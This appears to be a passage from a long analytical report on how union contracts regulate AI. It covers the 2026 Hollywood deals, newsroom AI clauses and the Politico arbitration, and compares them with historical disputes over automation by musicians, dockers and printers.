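The actors had more reason than the writers to reopen their AI terms, because the rules of 2023 had gaps that better technology exposed. They negotiated from 9 February to 15 March and again from 27 April to 2 May, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). The contract runs from July 2026 to June 2030. The talent agents' summary shows the main changes:

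| Situation | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Studio makes a replica from a film's own footage, without a scan | Not explicitly covered | Same protection as a scanned replica |
| Studio alters a performance to fit the script | No new consent needed | Only a script the actor had by the last day she performed the scene counts |
| Studio uses a replica it did not make | Consent; pay negotiable | Consent; at least the minimum day rate, plus residuals where a human would earn them |
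| Studio uses a replica for dubbing | No consent needed | Consent needed if filming starts in July 2027 or later |
| Studio uses a replica during a strike | No specific rule | Banned if the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
| Studio uses a synthetic performer in a human role | Notice and bargaining | Also a test of "significant additional value", with damages for breaches |

The change to "scripted" closes a loophole. Under the old wording, if an actor filmed a scene in which her character apologised, the studio could later rewrite it so that the character made a threat, alter the actor's performance to match, and argue that the new lines were "scripted".

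The strike rule protects the union's leverage, because a strike would do far less damage if a studio could finish a series with replicas of the strikers. But the rule covers only replicas of real people, so it would not by itself stop a studio from using synthetic performers instead. Another change makes a studio that sells a replica responsible for what the buyer does with it, unless the union approves the buyer. A studio must also have a business reason for asking to scan a performer, but it does not automatically have to tell the performer what the reason is.

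The union did not get the "Tilly tax", under which a studio using a synthetic performer would have paid the equivalent of a human performer's wages into a compensation fund. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the proposal was a "nonstarter" because studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The studios had made much the same argument against AI rules in 2023.

The studios agreed that they did not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brought "significant additional value". They have to show this value over both a human performer and a digital replica. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's executive director, argued that this narrows the exception considerably, since a replica can do almost anything a synthetic performer can. For a dangerous stunt, for example, the studio could use the replica of a union member, who would be paid. The contract does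 not define "significant additional value", so arbitrators (private judges whom both sides accept) will have to decide what it means.

It is unclear whether the agreed rule will deter studios as well as a tax would. Suppose a human performer would cost $40,000 and a synthetic one $5,000, a saving of $35,000. A $40,000 tax would always exceed that saving. Under the agreed rule, a studio with a 25% chance of losing an arbitration and paying $120,000 would face an expected cost of $30,000, leaving a gain of only $5,000. But if arbitrators usually accepted studios' reasons and the chance of losing was only 5%, the expected cost would be $6,000 and the studio would keep $29,000 of the saving. The deterrent will therefore depend heavily on the first few rulings. Crabtree-Ireland expects the whole procedure to take about a month, and the delay alone could discourage a production with a tight schedule.

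Members ratified the contract on 4 June with 91.42% in favour, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). This was a much higher share of the vote than in 2023, but only about 19% of eligible members voted, according to Dalton's Associated Press report, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026). About 17% of eligible members therefore voted yes, compared with 30% in 2023. Members unhappy with the AI terms may have abstained because the result was never in doubt.

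Other Hollywood unions then settled for four years as well. The directors ratified their contract on 25 June (Ray, 2026, *DGA Ratifies New 4-Year Deal Aimed at Protecting Jobs Amid Industry Slump*). Its AI terms strengthen directors' authority over AI-generated footage, require more openness about AI and training licences, and make employers fund a programme to teach directors new skills (Jackson Lewis, *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*). In late October, voice actors approved new agreements for television animation (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*). The writers' and actors' main contracts will expire within two months of each other in 2030, so both groups could strike together again.

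### Why nobody struck in 2026

The unions can reasonably argue that the long strikes of 2023 made another one unnecessary by giving the companies good reason to avoid it. August said that the companies "came ready to talk on day one", whereas in earlier rounds weeks had passed with no progress. Ellen Stutzman, another guild negotiator, had remarked before the talks that the studios took 148 days in 2023 to discover that they could negotiate.

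But the unions were also weaker than in 2023. Many members had been short of work for two years and could not easily afford to lose more. The actors' minimum rates will rise by 3% a year, compared with 7% in the first year of the 2023 contract, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*. Most of the writers' minimums will rise by only 1.5% in the first year.

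The AI terms fit this second explanation better. The studios agreed to ask for consent more often, to give notice, to bargain, and to pay minimum rates for some replicas. They refused both demands that would have put an automatic price on AI itself, the writers' share of training income and the Tilly tax. Crabtree-Ireland told an AFL-CIO meeting in March that collective bargaining had been "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI, Fortune reported. Bargaining has been quick, but so far it has been better at controlling what studios do with a particular actor's face than at making it expensive to replace actors.

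### Why jobs disappeared anyway

The 2023 contracts look like a failure if judged by employment. Television writing jobs under the guild's contract fell by 1,319 from 2023 to 2024, according to TheWrap. In its account of its 2026 deal, the guild blames the job losses on an "industry contraction".

The main reason was that studios ordered fewer films and series. Streaming companies had spent heavily to attract subscribers, but from about 2022 investors wanted profits instead. ArcaMax also cites productions moving overseas and fewer days of filming in Los Angeles. The strikes presumably caused part of the fall from 2023 to 2024, since studios commissioned little while writers were on strike.

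An AI clause can't prevent job losses that occur because studios order fewer shows, since it governs how a studio makes a show after deciding to make it. If a streaming service orders eight series instead of 12, and each employs eight writers, 32 writers lose their jobs even though the service has used no AI and broken no rule. To prevent this, a contract would have to oblige the service to order 12 series, and no studio would sign that.

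The AI clauses probably did not cause the losses. They could have done so only by making shows more expensive, and a ban on treating AI as a writer adds almost nothing to the cost of a series unless the studio was planning to do that. Other terms of the 2023 contracts, including higher pay and minimum staffing for writers' rooms, did add costs and may have led studios to drop a few marginal projects. But the fall began before the contracts and also affected directors and film crews, so it must have had larger causes.

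### How to tell whether the clauses saved work

August's statement that the protections held up is weak evidence that they saved jobs. He helped negotiate them, and the AI of 2023 to 2025 wrote poor scripts, so studios may not have tried to replace writers with it. In that case, the protections may be effective but have not yet been tested.

A better study would compare productions covered by the clauses with similar ones that are not, and would count workers per production so that a fall in orders did not distort the result. Micro-dramas, very short serials made for phones, might provide a comparison, since many of their producers have no union contract. If, for example, the average number of actors in an hour of finished drama fell from 20 to 18 under the SAG-AFTRA contract between 2026 and 2029, but from 20 to 11 in non-union micro-dramas, the difference of seven actors an hour would suggest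 that the contract had protected work. Micro-dramas have smaller budgets and less demanding audiences, so the study would also need to check whether actor numbers in the two kinds of production had been changing at the same rate before AI could generate convincing actors.

An assessment of the clauses would also have to count the total amount of work. If studios kept 18 actors per hour of drama in their union productions but bought half of their drama from non-union companies that used synthetic casts, the clauses would have protected the remaining jobs and perhaps hastened the loss of others.

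Individual cases could be more persuasive than averages. Under the 2026 contract, a studio has to notify SAG-AFTRA before using a synthetic performer in a human role. If a studio gave notice, the union objected and the studio then hired a person, the clause would have saved that job, at least for that production. If no studio ever gave notice, it would be harder to tell whether the rule had deterred them or they had never wanted synthetic performers, as they told the union when they refused the Tilly tax.

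## What AI clauses in union contracts require, and how they are enforced

Journalists usually negotiate with one employer at a time, so their AI clauses vary much more than Hollywood's. Some only require a publisher to tell the union about a new AI tool, while a few forbid layoffs caused by one.

The Washington-Baltimore News Guild's (2024) contract with Politico, a political news company, has some version of almost every type of AI clause. Nieman Lab, which covers the news business, quotes a stricter rule on human review from the 2024 contract at Ziff Davis, an online publisher.

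Suppose a publisher pays 60 journalists $90,000 a year each and buys a tool that does the tasks that fill a third of their time. The tool does the work of 20 people, and cutting 20 jobs would save $1.8 million a year in salaries.

| The employer must | Actual wording | What the union could do about the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Give notice | "at least sixty (60) calendar days' notice" (Politico) | Delay it by two months |
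| Negotiate before use | "good faith effects bargaining" (Politico) | Ask for fewer cuts or better severance during those two months |
| Keep a human in charge | "with the editorial review of human beings" (Ziff Davis) | Stop stories that no editor has checked |
| Limit monitoring | Surveillance "will not be used to assess or evaluate employees' job performance" (Politico) | Stop managers from judging staff on that data |
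| Obtain consent | A byline "shall not be used over their protest" (Politico) | Keep reporters' names off its stories, but not stop the stories |
| Pay for use | "appropriate credit" for work reused in another format (Politico) | Claim credit, but no fee |
| Retrain | "at POLITICO's expense, where practicable" | Help as many people as there are suitable vacancies |
| Refrain from layoffs | "no layoffs" because of AI for 15 months (Politico) | Stop the 20 layoffs until the guarantee runs out |

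A 60-day delay would cost the publisher about $300,000 in savings, so the union could offer to waive the delay in return for something else. But under Politico's clause, the bargaining takes place within the same 60 days, and if it fails the company "may implement its final proposal", so a patient publisher could wait out the period.

Politico's contract also gives ten extra weeks of severance to anyone who loses a job to new AI. A reporter with six years' service would get 22 weeks' pay, about $38,000, instead of 12 weeks' pay. Paying that to 20 people would cost roughly $760,000. The publisher would save that much on their salaries in five months, so the severance would help the reporters but do little to deter the publisher from replacing them.

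Requiring human review would preserve few jobs if checking is quick. For example, if five people used to write 40 short items a day, at an hour per item, and a tool now writes them, checking each item for 15 minutes would take ten hours a day, or slightly more than one of the five jobs.

A ban on layoffs protects far more. If a tenth of the staff leave each year and the publisher replaces nobody, losing 20 people would take nearly four years, longer than most of these contracts last. Not replacing staff hurts the beginners whom the publisher would otherwise have hired.

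### How common the clauses are

The NewsGuild's president told Axios that the union had between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions in July 2026. That count presumably includes contracts that only promise notice as well as contracts that ban layoffs, so it doesn't measure how much protection journalists get. Most American journalists also have no union contract. About one in six belonged to a union in 2022, according to a Pew survey cited by the Columbia Journalism Review, and another 41% said they would join one if they could.

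Better data exist on monitoring, which is a separate subject. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) uses a survey of 1,634 American union members that the polling firm YouGov conducted in early 2025. About 38% reported at least one clause on electronic monitoring or automated management. The most common clause, which 23% reported, requires the employer to notify workers before introducing such tools. In the same survey, 18% reported a right to an explanation of how the employer would use the data, and 12% reported a right to correct it.

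These figures do not measure protection from replacement. The 38% includes a lorry driver whose employer must disclose a camera in the cab, but excludes a reporter whose contract bans layoffs caused by AI and does not cover monitoring.

The survey also relied on what members knew about their contracts, and 42% did not know whether theirs had such a clause. If everyone who gave an answer was right, the true share could be anywhere from 38% to 80%. It is also puzzling that members with contracts from 2021 or earlier were more likely to report a clause (51%) than those with contracts from 2024 or 2025 (36%), since monitoring has spread in the meantime.

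Unions that had prepared to strike were about seven percentage points more likely to have a monitoring clause, and the difference remained after Hertel-Fernandez controlled for industry and union. Preparing to strike may have won these clauses, or stronger unions may be better at both preparing to strike and winning clauses.

### What newsrooms have agreed

ABC News accepted one of the stronger clauses in early 2025. The company promised not to lay off current employees because of generative AI, to give notice of new systems and negotiate over their impact, and to meet with the union twice a year.

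Other clauses prohibit AI from doing particular tasks, which protects some staff better than others. According to *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI* (Kaste, 2026), the newspaper agreed that AI would not write stories or interview sources. The union picketed in September because copy editors and photographers were still unprotected. In the 60-person newsroom, a clause like this would save few of the 20 jobs if the tool mainly edited copy.

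McClatchy, a newspaper chain, began by proposing "no limitation on the use of Artificial Intelligence" in any newsroom function, according to The Stand (2026), a labour news site in Washington State. Journalists at several of its papers in the region struck for a day in May. Staff in Washington and Idaho then ratified a three-year contract with protections against generative AI, according to KNKX's *Pacific Northwest newspapers secure contract with McClatchy* (2026). A reporter quoted in Salish Current's *Bellingham Herald union members ratify new contract after strike* (2026) called the AI language "pretty good" but was less pleased with the pay.

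CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) describes McClatchy's "content scaling agent", which rewrites reporters' stories for particular audiences. At a non-union McClatchy paper in Pennsylvania, the rewritten stories carry the reporter's name and a note that AI helped to produce them. Reporters at the unionised *Sacramento Bee* use their right to withhold their names, so the byline credits an editor and AI assistance instead, but the paper still publishes the stories. Reporters at the *Idaho Statesman* worried that refusing a byline would leave them with fewer page views, which their managers track.

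### The Politico arbitration

Politico's journalists spent 20 months negotiating their first contract, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO and E&E News staffers ink first contract*. The contract's AI article requires notice and bargaining. It also requires any AI that assists newsgathering to meet Politico's ethical standards and "involve human oversight".

In August 2024 Politico published AI-generated "Live Summaries" of the Democratic convention, and later of the vice-presidential debate. One summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which the newsroom's style guide prohibits, according to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025). The union began filing grievances, the formal complaints that start a contract dispute, in August 2024.

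In March 2025 Politico launched a second tool, Report Builder, which generated policy reports for paying subscribers from Politico journalists' work. *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* (Tani, 2025) reports that a staff member asked it about two invented lobby groups, the Basket Weavers Guild and the League of Left-Handed Plumbers. The tool answered that the basket weavers were lobbying Congress on data privacy and the plumbers on untaxed tips.

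The union argued that Politico had not given notice or bargained, and had let both tools publish without human oversight. According to *AI in Court*, an article by Boston DSA, a socialist group that supported the union, Politico replied that its technology and business staff had built the tools, so the journalists' contract did not cover them. Politico also described Report Builder as a test version, closer to a search engine than a replacement for journalists.

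The contract's wording gave Politico some support. Politico has to give notice only of AI that will "materially and substantively impact" journalists' duties, and the oversight rule refers to newsgathering. Arguably, neither clause covers a tool that writes reports for subscribers without involving a journalist. But Politico's deputy editor-in-chief, Joe Schatz, weakened this defence at the hearing in July 2025. He testified that Report Builder sat "outside the newsroom" and need not meet its standards (Roush, 2025, *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*). Asked whether he would publish some of the tool's faulty output as articles, Schatz said no, because it did "not reflect reality".

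The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he found that Politico had introduced both tools without the required notice, bargaining or human oversight. He wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". A better tool might have avoided that criticism, but the failure to give notice would have breached the contract even if the tools had made no mistakes.

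The two sides spent the next six months negotiating a remedy. In May 2026 Politico agreed to shut down Report Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. This was more than the clause guaranteed, since Politico could have launched both tools after giving 60 days' notice, as long as a human oversaw them. Politico may have decided that checking every report for every subscriber would cost more than the product was worth.

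Most of the public detail about the ruling comes from the union, but Politico's leaders did not dispute the result. They told staff that they respected the decision and that "we must adapt quickly" (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*).

The case did not test the rules on layoffs, and a union can win a dispute over software while its newsroom shrinks. In its releases, NewsGuild said the union had more than 270 journalists in December 2025 and more than 225 the following May. The first number may have been out of date, or people may have left for reasons unrelated to AI.

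### Monitoring at *The New York Times*

In May 2026 the Tech Guild, which represents technology staff at *The New York Times*, filed two grievances accusing the paper of using AI to monitor performance without notifying the union, according to NewsGuild of New York's *NewsGuild of NY, Tech Guild take legal action* (2026). The tools are DX, which measures software developers' productivity, and Glean, which searches a company's internal documents. The union told The Verge, whose report TechYes reproduces, that recent disciplinary notices read as if Glean had written them. Benjamin Harnett, an engineer who chairs the union's AI committee, compared the monitoring to setting reporters an arbitrary quota of stories.

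The Tech Guild has an enforcement problem that Politico's journalists did not, because only managers know what they do with productivity data, whereas anyone could see a faulty summary on Politico's home page. American law requires an employer to give a union the information it needs to bargain or enforce a contract. The union requested such information on 26 March, 22 April and 6 May, then filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board. The Times replied that it would answer in due course, as it had answered more than 80 earlier requests, according to Fox News' *New York Times Guild rallies for AI protections and fair contract terms*. An eight-week delay is not obviously unlawful for a broad request, but it is a long time for someone facing discipline.

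If the Tech Guild wins, managers may have to stop using the data or bargain over it. They could still replace engineers with AI, within any limits the contract sets on layoffs.

### Commonwealth Bank's reversal

A union can sometimes reverse job cuts without relying on an AI clause. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. It took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

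In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant, and let the staff keep their roles, move to others or leave. Under Australian law, a redundancy is genuine only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job and has met any duty to consult in the relevant award or agreement. The union could therefore argue on the facts that the bank still needed the jobs done, which its members knew from working on the phones.

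The law protected the 45 people because the bank's forecast was wrong. If the bot had been able to answer the calls, the same argument would have failed, since the law would not have required the bank to keep them.

### Where clauses are weak

Politico's contract is stronger than many, but it leaves the company several ways to avoid its AI provisions. The company promises only that it "will seek to" make AI-related cuts by not replacing people who leave. It owes extra severance only when AI causes the layoff, so it might owe nothing extra if it blamed falling advertising instead.

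Management-rights clauses, which list what the employer may decide alone, can also weaken an AI clause. Politico keeps the right to subcontract work and to obtain content from freelancers or other companies. The AI article covers technology that Politico adopts, so if Politico bought 40 short items a day from an outside firm that used AI, the union would have a harder case than it had against Report Builder. The firm's workers would be outside the bargaining unit, and the contract would not protect them. The union also cannot take the number of people Politico lays off to arbitration.

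Arbitration is slow. If each side uses all the time the contract allows, it takes 115 working days, or 23 weeks, from the event to the choice of an arbitrator. The contract sets no deadline for the hearing or the ruling. The first Politico grievance took 15 months to reach a ruling and 21 to reach a remedy, and Report Builder stayed available for more than a year. The guarantee against AI layoffs, which also lasted 15 months, had expired before the hearing began.

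The whole contract expires on 31 January 2027. American law generally keeps pay and conditions in place while the parties negotiate a new contract, but the right to arbitrate grievances at Politico lasts only for the contract's term. The contract explicitly preserves the company's right to lay people off after expiry. In return, the journalists regain the right to strike. Their protection will then depend more on how much a strike would cost Politico than on an arbitrator.

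### German works councils

German employees have some comparable rights by statute, so they don't have to win them in negotiations or renew them every three years. One is the works council's power to block monitoring software. The statute refers to devices "designed" to monitor behaviour or performance, but the courts have long applied it to any device that can do so. That includes most workplace software, because it records who did what and when. A German newspaper that wanted to use DX or Glean in the same way as *The New York Times* would normally need the council's agreement first.

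Employers do not always need workers' agreement to allow AI tools. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The court found that the company was not monitoring staff, because it could not see what they typed, and that its rules on using the tool concerned how staff did their work, which the employer may decide alone.

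The council's rights over the replacement of workers are weaker. Since 2021 the statute has expressly required employers to inform and consult the council when they plan to use AI in work processes, but this does not let the council veto the plan. The council can still bargain over a monitoring feature and, because delay is expensive for the employer, may win other concessions in return for agreeing to it.

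News publishers have a further exemption, which protects press freedom. A German publisher that cut 20 of its 60 journalists would not have to negotiate with the council over whether or how to do so. The council would still have a right to a compensation plan, so journalists who were replaced would get something like the severance in Politico's contract, although an arbitration panel could set the amount. German journalists would be considerably better protected against monitoring than most of their American colleagues.

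### The employers' case for flexibility

Employers mainly object that nobody can write sensible rules for a technology that changes every few months. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation whose staff struck for a day in April 2026 partly over AI, would not put explicit guarantees in a multi-year contract. Its product chief, Tyson Evans, told the *Columbia Journalism Review* it was "too soon to know exactly where these tools will end up". *The New York Times* already requires human review of generative AI under its editorial principles, but is reluctant to put that rule in a contract. *The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI* (Wexler, 2026) reports that Canadian employers have made the same argument.

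The objection has some force. A 2024 contract that banned AI from transcribing interviews because it made too many errors might now waste reporters' time. A publisher bound by a notice period also competes with non-union sites and AI companies that summarise the news, and unlike a Hollywood studio, it cannot assume that its rivals have accepted the same terms. If its readers leave, the union's members lose their jobs despite the contract.

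But flexibility also lets the *Times* drop its own principle whenever it likes, whereas it would need the union's agreement to drop the same rule from a contract. Staff have reason to want that assurance when the company's interests may change. Mathias Döpfner, chief executive of Politico's owner, Axel Springer, has told staff that companies which fail to use AI extensively will disappear.

The University of Toronto and its staff union reached a compromise in autumn 2026, after 6,100 staff came close to striking over job security. Their contract includes a letter of intent on AI, which recognises the need to protect employees' data, have people review employment decisions, offer AI training and monitor AI's effect on administrative work. A member of the bargaining team called it "the first point on the board", but it gives no outright protection from replacement.

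The argument about fast-changing technology is much weaker against clauses that only require notice and negotiation. Politico could have complied with its notice clause without predicting what AI would be able to do in 2027, because it only had to tell the union what it was about to launch and wait 60 days. Employers may still dislike the delay, but that is an objection to sharing control with the union.

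## Earlier disputes over machines that replaced skilled workers

Musicians bargained over records, dockers over containers and printers over computers long before journalists bargained over AI. Enough time has passed to see what happened to the earlier workers' jobs. The disputes differ in whose skill the machine replaced, whether the workers could stop production, whether the employer needed them to run the machine, and what each side traded.

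### The Luddites

In March 1811 stocking makers in Nottinghamshire began breaking knitting frames, and they soon adopted the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. The knitters earned their living on the stocking frame, which dated from 1589, although "Luddite" now means someone who dislikes technology. They objected to merchants who cut rates, hired people without an apprenticeship and sold "cut-ups", cheap stockings sewn from pieces of wide fabric. They often spared the frames of merchants who paid the customary rate. Like the agency's translators, the knitters complained mainly about deskilling.

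In a 1952 essay on machine breakers, the historian Eric Hobsbawm called such attacks "collective bargaining by riot". Unions were illegal, and knitters scattered across hundreds of villages could not easily hold a strike, but they could stop production by smashing a frame. Some merchants raised the rates they paid for a while. The knitters also asked Parliament to regulate the trade. The Commons passed a bill in 1812, but the Lords rejected it.

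Yorkshire's croppers, who raised and trimmed the surface of woollen cloth, risked losing their work to less skilled workers using gig mills and shearing frames. In April 1812 croppers attacked Rawfolds Mill, and its defenders killed two of them. The government sent about 12,000 troops to the disturbed counties, made frame-breaking punishable by death, and hanged 17 men at York in January 1813.

E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) gives figures for what followed. Yorkshire had five gig mills in 1806 and 72 in 1817. By then, fewer than a quarter of the 3,378 croppers had full work, while 1,445 had some and 1,170 had none. The slump after the Napoleonic Wars was partly to blame, but the trade never recovered. The knitters still had work, but their standard of living fell. The number of knitting frames grew from about 30,000 in 1812 to about 48,000 in 1844, and "as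 poor as a stockinger" became a common saying.

### The musicians who stopped making records

American cinemas employed 22,000 musicians in 1926, the year Warner Brothers introduced films with synchronised sound. According to *The Musicians and Petrillo* (Leiter, 1953), an orchestra of 15 cost a cinema owner $46,800 a year, while sound equipment for a large cinema cost at most $15,000. Excluding running costs, owners could recover the price of the equipment in about four months. By 1934 only 4,100 musicians still had theatre jobs.

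The American Federation of Musicians spent nearly $1 million on a campaign against "canned music". More than three million people sent in coupons to support it, but they still went to sound films. In 1931 the union's president admitted that the union could no longer strike successfully, because a cinema with sound equipment could open without musicians.

Record companies were more vulnerable, since they needed musicians to make new records. James Petrillo, who became the union's president in 1940, argued that musicians were unusual in creating the machine that replaced them. *The Silence Was Deafening* (Mars, 2016) quotes Petrillo's imaginary radio manager, who tells a musician that "we've got all your stuff on records, so we don't need you anymore". Writers whose books AI companies have used to train their models make much the same complaint.

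On 1 August 1942 the union's members stopped making commercial records. The companies could wait because they had stockpiled recordings, and a wartime shortage of shellac limited how many discs they could press. Decca, which had a smaller stockpile, settled in September 1943. Columbia and RCA Victor held out until November 1944. By then they had more shellac, but Decca was recording almost all the new songs and had signed the violinist Jascha Heifetz, who had long recorded only for RCA Victor. Petrillo had ignored an order from the National War Labor Board and a request from President Roosevelt. In a 1942 Gallup poll, 73% of Americans favoured legal action to stop him, about the same share as sided with the Hollywood writers in 2023.

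The companies agreed to pay a royalty on every record, from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent disc to five cents on a $2 one. The union put the money into a fund and used it to hire members for free concerts in schools, hospitals and parks. The fund collected about $4.5 million and, according to Mars, paid 45,000 musicians. That averages at most $100 each over about three years. In 1947 the Taft-Hartley Act banned payments of this kind to unions. According to Music Performance Trust Fund (2022), a second strike, which lasted 11 months in 1948, led to a successor fund that the union and the companies oversaw together. The successor fund still pays for free concerts.

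The royalty did not bring back the old jobs. Theatres employed about 4,100 musicians in 1950, about the same number as in 1934. Radio stations could still play records, and in 1949 they provided only 2,450 steady staff jobs.

The royalty also divided the union. Musicians who made records had given up that income for 27 months, and the money went mostly to members who had never recorded. In Allegro's *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016), the session musician Jay Berliner calls Petrillo "their enemy". A group in Los Angeles formed a rival union and in 1958 won the right to represent television musicians. Its members rejoined the old union in 1961, after it agreed to give half the fund's income to the people who played on the records. Any collective payment for AI training would raise the same question of whether the money should go to the people whose work the companies used or to the people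 who lost commissions.

### Dockers and the container

Dockers on the American West Coast gave up their work rules in return for money while employers would still pay a lot to end them. Their contracts and customs had limited how much cargo a crane's sling could carry, fixed the size of each work gang and sometimes required men to handle the same goods twice. Harry Bridges, the president of their union, thought machines would come anyway and wanted members to get a share of the savings.

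Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) gave employers the right to "utilize labor-saving devices" and to stop hiring "unnecessary men". In return they promised $5 million a year for five and a half years. With $1.5 million already set aside, that came to $29 million. It paid for retirement benefits and for a guarantee of weekly pay, which had several limits:

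- It covered only "present fully registered" men, so newer dockers with partial registration and anyone hired later got nothing from it.
- It applied when the new methods reduced a docker's hours, but not when trade was slack.
- It would shrink if the fund ran short.
- A stoppage that broke the agreement could cost the fund up to $13,650 a day.

The union could close every port on the coast, and employers needed dockers to drive the winches and cranes. Trade also grew in the 1960s, which postponed the worst effects. Containers then spread faster than the negotiators had expected, and in 1971 the dockers began a strike that lasted 134 days, with a court-ordered break. The strike won them a stronger pay guarantee. Air Freight News quotes Lincoln Fairley, the union's former research director, who wrote in 1979 that the dockers' setback was "only temporary". He had helped to negotiate the plan,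 so he was hardly impartial, but the dockers who remained, though fewer, did keep well-paid jobs.

Freeman writes in *A Useful and Remunerative Job*, a chapter of *Working-Class New York* (2000), that the New York dockers' union accepted smaller gangs in 1964 in return for at least 1,600 hours' pay a year for regular dockers. More than 35,000 men had registered for dock work there in 1954. In 1989 about 8,000 moved 50% more cargo, or between six and seven times as much each. Machines caused only part of the decline in jobs. Before the first container ship sailed, a public commission had set out to remove casual workers and criminals from the docks.

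The remaining dockers can still stop trade. On 1 October 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association, which represents about 45,000 dockers on the East and Gulf coasts, closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. Members returned to work after employers offered a pay rise of about 62% over six years, and negotiators spent the next three months on automation. The contract, which members ratified in February 2025 with almost 99% in favour, runs until September 2030. It continues a ban on fully automated terminals but allows some partly automated cranes if employers add jobs alongside them. Unlike the West Coast union, which traded away its restrictions on machines in 1960, the East Coast union kept its main restriction and also got the pay rise. Nobody can yet tell how many jobs this will save.

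### The New York printers

In 1962, New York's newspaper printers had unusual control over new machines. They set type on the Linotype, a machine that cast each line in hot metal. Their union, Local 6 of the International Typographical Union, included the foremen, and Freeman writes that it had "a virtual veto over automation". The publishers wanted to run Linotypes from punched paper tape, which required fewer skilled operators, and later to replace hot metal with computers and photographic typesetting.

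In December 1962 the local struck four newspapers, and the owners of the others locked out their staff. The dispute lasted 114 days. Printers across the country voted by 62,913 to 21,869 to give 3% of their earnings to the strike fund. Sherman (2012), in *The Long Goodbye*, reports that the publishers had offered $9.20 more a week and that the printers settled for $12.63. The printers gained more on technology. The publishers could use tape only within strict limits, could not lay anyone off because of it, and had to share the savings.

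The promise to share savings could let a union block a new machine. When the *New York Post* tried to install a typesetting computer, the union demanded half of the wage savings, according to TIME's *Unions*. The paper's owner, Dorothy Schiff, gave up the computer.

Sherman thinks the strike helped put four newspapers out of business. After it ended, the *Herald Tribune* sold 92,000 fewer copies a day and its payroll was about $1.3 million a year higher. It closed in 1966. But television was already taking the papers' advertising, and several had been in trouble before the strike. The union's president, Bertram Powers, had called the strike only at papers he considered financially sound, and the other owners chose to close theirs too.

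By May 1974 New York's *Daily News* could print two million papers a day without its printers, and it locked them out for 18 days. Two months later their union won an 11-year contract with the *Daily News* and *The New York Times* that guaranteed jobs for life to 1,785 printers, 810 of them at the *Times*, according to History of Information's *The New York Times and NY Daily News Introduce Typesetting Automation*. In return, both papers could automate as much as they liked, ignore seniority when assigning work, and leave posts empty when people left. They offered $2,500 to anyone who agreed to retire. Union members approved the deal by 1,009 votes to 41, according to TIME's *The Press*.

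The publishers' reasons for paying so much are unclear, since one of them could already print without the printers. The *Times* may have been less ready to do so, and both papers probably wanted a quick conversion that other unions would not disrupt. The papers also knew that the guarantee would cost less every year as printers retired.

The *Times* set its last page in hot metal in July 1978. In 2012, according to Sherman, it still employed one printer under the 1974 guarantee. At *The Washington Post*, which signed a similar agreement in 1974, a first round of buyouts cut the number of printers from about 1,000 to 800. Around 500 remained in October 1980, and the last left soon after 2000, according to The American Postal Worker's *Newspaper Union Survives 150 Years of Changes, Then All But Disappears* (2003). The national union shrank from about 120,000 members in the late 1960s to 45,000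 in 1986, when it merged with the Communications Workers of America.

Other newspaper workers lost bargaining power, because once managers could produce a paper without most of its staff, they had less to fear from a strike by journalists or drivers. Freeman argues that this helped the *News* and the *Post* attack their remaining unions two decades later.

### The London printers at Wapping

London's newspaper printers had also kept out computers for years, but they lost almost everything in a single dispute. Rupert Murdoch's News International, which published *The Times*, *The Sunday Times*, *The Sun* and the *News of the World*, secretly equipped a new plant at Wapping in east London. Journalists there could type their stories into a computer, so compositors, who set the type, were no longer needed. The print unions rejected the company's demands for flexible working and a ban on strikes,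 and their members walked out on 24 January 1986.

News International dismissed about 5,500 strikers and printed all four papers that weekend, with members of the electricians' union running the presses. Most of the journalists crossed the picket line after the company offered them a £2,000 rise. A road haulage firm delivered the papers instead of the railways, whose unions might have refused to carry them. Under British law, an employer who dismissed everyone on strike generally owed them no compensation, and the company's solicitors had advised before the walkout that dismissing strikers would be the cheapest way to get rid of the workforce. When one of the print unions tried to stop wholesalers from distributing the papers, a court seized its assets.

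The unions gave up in February 1987, after 54 weeks. Their members got some compensation but did not get their jobs back. Other national newspapers soon left Fleet Street and cut their print staff.

Technology does not explain why the New York printers got jobs for life while the London printers were dismissed, since employers in both cities could already print without them. In 1962 the New York printers had the support of the city's main union federation and of an alliance of ten newspaper unions that their leader, Powers, had brought together. In London, Murdoch found electricians, journalists and lorry drivers who would work without the printers. He also had another plant, so the strikers at the old ones could not stop production.

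### Workers who did not fight

Historians write about disputes like these partly because they were dramatic, which could make resistance look more common and more effective than it was. Connecting telephone calls by hand, for example, was one of the most common jobs for young American women in the early twentieth century, but operators in New England put up little organised resistance to automatic exchanges. They had won a strike in 1919 but lost another in 1923.

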